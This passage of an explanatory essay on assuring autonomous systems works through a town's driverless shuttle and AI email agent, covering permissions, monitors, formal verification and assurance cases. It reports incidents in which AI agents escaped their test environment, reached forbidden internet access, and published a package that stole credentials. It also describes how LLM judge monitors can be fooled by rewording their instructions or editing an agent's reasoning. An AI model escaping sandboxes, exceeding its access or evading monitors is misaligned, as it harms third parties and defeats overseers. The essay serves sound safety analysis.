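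Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only what was recorded, and that logs record which notes and tools an agent used but not which of them caused its decision. The evidence also goes out of date faster than the shuttle's did. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed its tests and regularly giving it a sample of the live agent's work. If the two begin to differ, the live agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour, and the old results may no longer apply.

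### Permissions that hold outside the model

The town can limit what an agent does more precisely than it can limit a vehicle. An agent without access to the bank account can't pay a forged invoice, however persuasive the email. Software outside the model can also check each action before it happens and block any that break a rule, whatever the model's reasoning was. The shuttle's braking monitor works in a similar way.

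Limits of this kind are weaker when the tools are general. A rule can forbid payments, but an agent that can write programs and browse the web may be able to make one in a way the rule doesn't cover. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read the passenger list and send email can leak the list.

Unlike a speed limiter, a limit on an agent may also have to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it. OpenAI's models used a great deal of computing to get out of their environment. A boundary strong enough against accidents may not hold against a capable agent with a task it can't finish inside the boundary, so security has to improve as the models do. OpenAI has since built more isolated environments and further restricted internet access.

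An agent's operating domain is also harder to specify than a car's. Car makers can specify weather, road types and speeds. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe a battlefield as neatly, particularly when an enemy is trying to create conditions outside the description. The town's agent is an easier case, because the town could restrict it to messages from registered passengers about their own bookings.

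### Monitors that have to judge meaning

Every action by a software agent passes through a computer that can record, delay or block it. The shuttle's monitor has about a second to prevent a collision, but the town could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes with little disruption.

Bad actions are hard to recognise because no simple measurement separates a proper cancellation from a mistaken one. Developers therefore often use a second language model as a judge, which reads the agent's actions and reasoning. AISI reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Richard and colleagues describe studies in which a judge gave a different verdict after testers reworded its instructions without changing their meaning. They also describe studies in which editing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, raised the judge's rate of false positives by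 up to 90%. They consider these judges better for deciding what people should look at than for certifying a system.

False alarms are a problem here too. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and raised a false alarm on 1% of the others would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs.

Somebody also has to act on the alarms. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled an outage on the same server in early July did not know how significant this was, so they rebuilt the server and testing resumed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

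### Undoing, stopping and giving up

Many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse. The town can restore yesterday's timetable from a backup, or have the agent draft messages for a person to send. Stopping an agent is also safer than stopping a vehicle on the road, because a paused agent doesn't block an ambulance, though passengers may miss a message they needed.

Actions that reach beyond the town's own computers can do harm before anyone reverses them. The registry removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems and stolen a security company's credentials. The engineers should therefore put the strictest checks on sending, publishing and paying, and can be less strict about actions inside the agent's own files.

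Agents also need a fallback for tasks they can't do. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of its incident. The town could let its agent return a task unfinished, with an explanation, and count that as an acceptable result in training and tests. Otherwise, when the agent can't find a legitimate way to obtain a spare part, it may use an illegitimate one.

Extra copies of the same model add little protection, because an email that fooled one would probably fool them all. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend buying models from different suppliers.

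Having a person approve each action is a weak safeguard if the agent proposes hundreds an hour. A high approval rate can result from a better agent or from staff who have stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often people reject a proposal and why. The town could also insert a few plainly wrong proposals and count how many the staff catch.

Richard and colleagues propose handling the uncertainty that remains after these measures by giving each approval an expiry condition and an owner. The town might approve its agent for three months, or until somebody changes the model, adds a tool or sees the agent's behaviour drift from the frozen copy, whichever comes first. A named person would then have to review the new evidence and decide whether the town should keep using the agent.

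## Is the remaining uncertainty intrinsic to the capability?

The town wants an agent that can handle emails nobody predicted, which is also why nobody can test the agent on all of them. Richard and colleagues note that the properties that make agents useful are often the ones that make them hard to evaluate. A stronger argument holds that the two can't be separated at all:

1. People value such a system because it acts well in situations that nobody specified.
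2. Checking all its actions beforehand would require somebody to specify those situations.
3. Removing all the uncertainty would therefore remove the capability.

The claim about value applies more to some systems than to others. Most of the shuttle's laps are routine, and a tram on fenced rails could carry the same passengers. The shuttle needs to handle unexpected situations mainly so that it can share the street and run without a driver. The control-room agent is useful mostly because it can handle unexpected requests, since a web form would be enough if the town could list every request in advance.

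### Proofs about cases nobody listed

Engineers can sometimes check a program's behaviour in situations they haven't listed. For example, a program can sort numbers the way many people sort a hand of cards, taking them one at a time and inserting each in its proper place among those already sorted. A single number is in order. If the first k numbers are in order, inserting the next one in its place leaves k + 1 numbers in order. This proves that the program sorts lists of any length, including infinitely many that nobody will ever write down.

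The claim about checking is therefore false as stated. Engineers need only a description that covers every situation, not a specification of each one. This is easy for the sorting program because its input can only be a list of numbers. One sentence is enough to say that it should return the same numbers, ordered from smallest to largest.

The shuttle's braking proof works the same way. It covers every solid object that the lidar detects far enough ahead, including objects nobody has thought of. But it doesn't cover the whole town, because nobody can state in a sentence what acting well in the market square involves, or show that a description of the square is complete. In an open environment, a weaker form of the claim still holds. Any check made beforehand depends on a description of the surroundings that may be incomplete.

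### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

A beginner can't predict a strong chess engine's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine, but the beginner can be almost certain of losing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a similar example of a grandmaster and a novice, though as a warning about what people should expect from a conflict with AI systems much more intelligent than they are.

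Uncertainty about what a system will do is therefore different from uncertainty about the result. The town doesn't need to know whether the shuttle will pass a parked van or wait behind it, as long as the shuttle hits nobody. Runtime assurance relies on this difference. It lets the neural network choose any speed and steering angle while a simple monitor limits the harm.

However, there is more reason to be confident in the chess engine than in the shuttle, because the engine has won many games under the same rules as the next one will have, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The shuttle's next lap may include something that none of its earlier laps did.

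The difference between actions and harm also helps more with the shuttle, which can do only a few kinds of harm, than with an agent, which can do harm in almost as many ways as it can be useful. The argument that the remaining uncertainty is intrinsic to the capability is therefore considerably stronger for the agent.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several mathematical results seem to show that nobody can ever verify a sufficiently capable AI. The best known goes back to Alan Turing, who proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used an extension of this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre in Cambridge, sets out the reasoning:

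1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever do something unsafe.
2. Take any harmless program and add an unsafe action at the very end.
3. The new program does something unsafe only if the original one stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

CSER replies that the theorem rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers can also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (De Melo, 2024) likewise recommends building systems that are certain to stop, instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards.

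*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that verifying one fixed system at one moment may be possible. But it proves that no algorithm can always tell, from a system's current safety certificate, whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

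This result, too, is about every possible modification, but the town could allow each change to its agent only after someone had checked it. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, some speed or some exactness in the guarantee. This is fair, but a system can give up some generality and still be very useful.

Two other results have a similar weakness when applied to the town's decision. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier can certify every acceptable case once the cases are complex enough, however much computing power it has. But a verifier that fails to certify some safe actions can still block all the unsafe ones. On the shuttle, those failures would cause needless waiting, not collisions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan,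 2025) finds that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. But it defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability, and nobody holds a bus driver to either standard.

The theorems suggest that stronger guarantees reduce the capability somewhat, but they don't show that removing the uncertainty would eliminate it. There is a little experimental evidence of such a reduction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one in which a checker intercepted most of the unsafe actions of agents carrying out transactions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely.

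### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that proofs could cover far more than they do now. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, is a family of methods with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

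For the shuttle, the specification might be that it never touches a person while moving. The world model would include the street, the brakes and the pedestrians. As in reachability analysis, it could include a set of possible movements for each pedestrian, and the verifier would approve a manoeuvre only if it was safe for every movement in those sets. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because they doubt anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable.

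They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, and they think AI developers similarly need theory as well as tests.

The guarantee applies to the world model, so its value depends on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

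(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose the shuttle's model is wrong in no more than one second in a million. A 20-minute lap has 1,200 seconds, so the guarantee allows an unsafe event on about one lap in 830, or roughly every 17 days. To guarantee an unsafe event on fewer than one lap in a million, the model would have to be wrong in less than one second in 1.2 billion. By the 3/p rule, confirming that would take 3.6 billion seconds without an error, the same 171 years of service the shuttle would need without any proof.

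The proof still helps, because most errors in the model would do no harm. A pedestrian who moves faster than the model allows is usually nowhere near the shuttle. Engineers can also test assumptions about pedestrians without a shuttle. A hundred cameras on similar streets could record 3.6 billion seconds in less than two years, and every town with a shuttle could use the result. But people may behave differently around a driverless vehicle, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention drivers who become more aggressive once they are used to such vehicles.

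### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson also points out that driverless cars, despite the money spent on them, come with no formal guarantee that they won't crash.

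In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that no model is perfect but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature may be right without predicting the exact temperature. The paper adds that a proven limit on the probability of harm is useful even if the limit isn't zero, and that a monitor can switch to a cautious fallback when observations contradict the model. It also points out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed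 Safe AI makes them explicit.

That last point is persuasive, but writing assumptions down doesn't reveal the missing ones. A valid proof about the shuttle could still fail to hold in practice because of the mirror, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the same warning about verified robot programs.

The specification can be wrong too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when researchers translate plain-language rules into formal ones, the grammar is usually right but the meaning is often wrong. A proof based on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

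The idea has had its largest practical trial in a British government programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the funding agency dropped a plan to pay for specialised AI and put more into tools for proof, because general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. The current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has also become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of the environment is software that engineers can describe exactly.

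Ammann expects AI to produce proofs on a far larger scale, and notes that trust will then rest on the specifications and assumptions that people have to inspect. If she is right, proofs will take little effort to produce, and the remaining uncertainty will be about whether those specifications and assumptions are correct.

### In principle and for now

Some of the remaining uncertainty is there only because today's methods are weak:

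| What the town doesn't know | What could remove it | How long it will last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the pedestrian detector obeys a rule that somebody has written down | Faster verification, or networks designed for it | Until the tools improve |
| Why the detector misses certain people | A better understanding of the network's internal workings | Until researchers gain it |
| Whether a fatal failure is rarer than one in a billion laps | More laps than anyone can wait for, or strong evidence of another kind | Probably for the shuttle's whole life |
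| Whether the rules say what the town really wants | Experience and discussion, though never with certainty | Indefinitely |
| What will turn up in the streets next year | Nothing | Always |

Only the uncertainties in the last two rows look intrinsic in principle. Neither depends on artificial intelligence, since the driver of an ordinary bus faces them too. They come from acting in an open town, which is what the capability is for. Speed limits, soft bumpers and monitors still reduce the harm they can lead to.

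### The comparison with people

Nobody tests a bus driver in every situation either. Suppose a driving test covers 15 miles. By the 3/p rule, a faultless test shows only that the driver makes a serious mistake less than once every five miles. Most societies accept such a test, even though one serious mistake every five miles would be a terrible standard.

Licensing authorities can accept the uncertainty left by a short driving test because they know a great deal about the candidate before it starts. Candidates have spent years crossing roads, can recognise a mirror, and don't want to die. Experience with millions of earlier drivers also shows roughly how people who pass such tests go on to drive. In Bayesian terms, most of the confidence in a new driver comes from the prior. The comparison therefore shows that accepting uncertainty can be reasonable, but not that a short test is enough for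 a machine, whose developers have to build that prior from other evidence.

Tate and colleagues base a system of licences for autonomous machines on the same comparison. They note that a driver's licence provides enough assurance for its purpose, not proof beyond all doubt, and that it has limits, such as a car licence not covering buses. In their example, a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind and tall obstacles first gets a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later licences add either stronger winds or obstacles, and the last one covers the two in combination.

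One important difference between people and machines is that identical machines can all make the same mistake. Suppose 500 towns each have one bus, and a new kind of reflective coat comes into fashion. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of failing to recognise a person wearing one, about five will fail. If the towns instead use 500 copies of one shuttle, and the design has a 1% chance of this fault, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 500 will. The average is five in both cases, but a country can deal with five failures more easily than with 500 at once.

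Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two AI models can fail together for the same reason, and that tests of a single system can't show this. Waymo's cars shared a fault in how they responded to school buses, and Cruise's shared one in how they pulled over after a collision.

People aren't fully independent, since Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes. Identical machines also have advantages. A safe mile driven by one shuttle is evidence about all 500, while one driver's safe mile is little evidence about another driver, and a good repair can reach every copy within days. This favours releasing identical machines gradually, so that the first towns can discover a shared fault before the machines reach the rest.

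### Building an assurance case

The town still has to decide whether to run the shuttle, and it can set out its reasons in an assurance case. Tate and colleagues break a broad claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the engineers claim that the shuttle will stop before touching anybody who stands in its lane at least 14.8 metres ahead, even if the main software ignores that person. This needs three things to be true:

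| Narrower claim | Evidence | Why the evidence applies in the town | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lidar detects the person | 600 track runs with dummies and no misses | The dummies reflect laser light as clothed people do, and the runs included rain | Spray, or dirt on the lens |
| The monitor brakes in time | A proof of its code and measurements of its delay | The shuttle runs the same code on the same computer | A software update |
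| The brakes are strong enough | Track tests, and a check at every stop in service | The check measures the actual brakes | Ice, which the operating domain excludes |

The lidar evidence is the weakest part of the case in the table. By the 3/p rule, 600 clean runs show only that the lidar misses fewer than one person in 200, so the whole claim can't be stronger than that, no matter how good the proof of the code is.

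Suppose the main software fails to brake for somebody in the lane on one lap in 1,000. If the lidar's misses are independent of those failures, the evidence supports an upper limit of one such collision in 200,000 laps, or about one in 11 years. To lower the limit to one in a century, the engineers would need about 5,300 clean runs, which would take less than two months at a hundred runs a day. More tests of the code or the brakes would hardly change the limit.

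The assumption of independence also needs to be justified. If the main software ignores somebody because of a mirror, the lidar may miss that person too. A reviewer can ask about this when the argument is written out, but might not think to ask after reading only test reports. Even with a written argument, the reviewer may not ask, and a case written to win approval may skip the awkward points.

### How much risk is reasonable

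Someone still has to judge whether a limit of one collision in 11 years is low enough to approve the shuttle. Nolte and colleagues cite the car industry's standard, which defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable by "valid societal or moral concepts", but the definition sets no numerical threshold.

British safety law offers a more practical test, which *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues) describes briefly. The test requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" and sorts them into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Under it, the town would have to fit a cheap bumper strip even though the shuttle was already safer than the bus it replaced, but wouldn't have to double the cost of the service to remove a tiny risk.

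Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits through collective deliberation, not leave them to developers. In the town, this would mean consulting people besides the passengers, because a cyclist who never rides the shuttle bears some of the risk and gets little of the benefit.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues call the decision to put an agent into service "a continuing act" because the evidence goes out of date. They propose that residual uncertainty should have an expiry condition and a named owner, and this works for the shuttle too. If all its test laps took place between April and September, the town could approve it until the end of November. The approval might end earlier if the engineers retrained the pedestrian detector, the route changed, or the fallback began to take control twice as often.

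The owner might be the town's head of transport, who would keep a list of what nobody knows about the shuttle and have the power to suspend it.

Other industries already do parts of this. Richard and colleagues mention plans that let makers of medical devices get a limited range of changes approved in advance, so that each small update doesn't require reviewing the whole case again. Tate and colleagues recommend recertifying learning systems regularly, and expect that testing them may never end.

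Nobody has yet worked out how much a system's behaviour must change before earlier evidence about it is no longer valid, and Richard and colleagues list this as a main unsolved problem. Renewal and ownership can also fail for human reasons. Renewal becomes a formality if it is always granted, and an owner without the power to stop the service can only take the blame after a failure.

### Reasonable judgement in war

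The same question divides people who work on the law of autonomous weapons. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks on military targets that would do excessive harm to civilians. A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own target may not know what it will hit, or where and when.

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull argues that this doesn't by itself make the weapon unlawful. The law requires commanders to make a reasonable judgement in good faith from the information they have or should have. It doesn't require certainty or hold them responsible for every civilian death regardless of what they knew. Long-range missiles raise the same difficulty, because circumstances can change while they are in flight.

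Trumbull accepts that some uncertainty is a serious legal problem. A tank is always a military target, but a bridge may be one only while the enemy is using it. A weapon that attacks the bridge many hours after launch may destroy something that has become purely civilian.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a firmer rule that would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. Blanchard and colleagues quote the 2021 version, in which the ICRC wrote that unpredictable autonomous weapons "should be expressly ruled out", notably because of their indiscriminate effects.

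Blanchard and colleagues object that such a ban would be hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. They would weigh it along with other factors, such as how much damage the weapon can do. A very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm.

The two positions are closer than they sound. The ICRC asks for predictable effects, not predictable actions, so a drone that searches a small stretch of open sea for an hour could meet that requirement even if nobody knew which ship it would attack. Trumbull also requires the commander to have enough information for a reasonable judgement, which the commander may not have if the drone will search a crowded city unlike anywhere its developers tested it. The ICRC's rule would forbid that weapon, or that use of it, in advance. Trumbull would leave the decision to a judgement about the weapon's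 abilities, how the commander uses it and where. This is more flexible but relies on a commander at war to recognise how little anybody knows.
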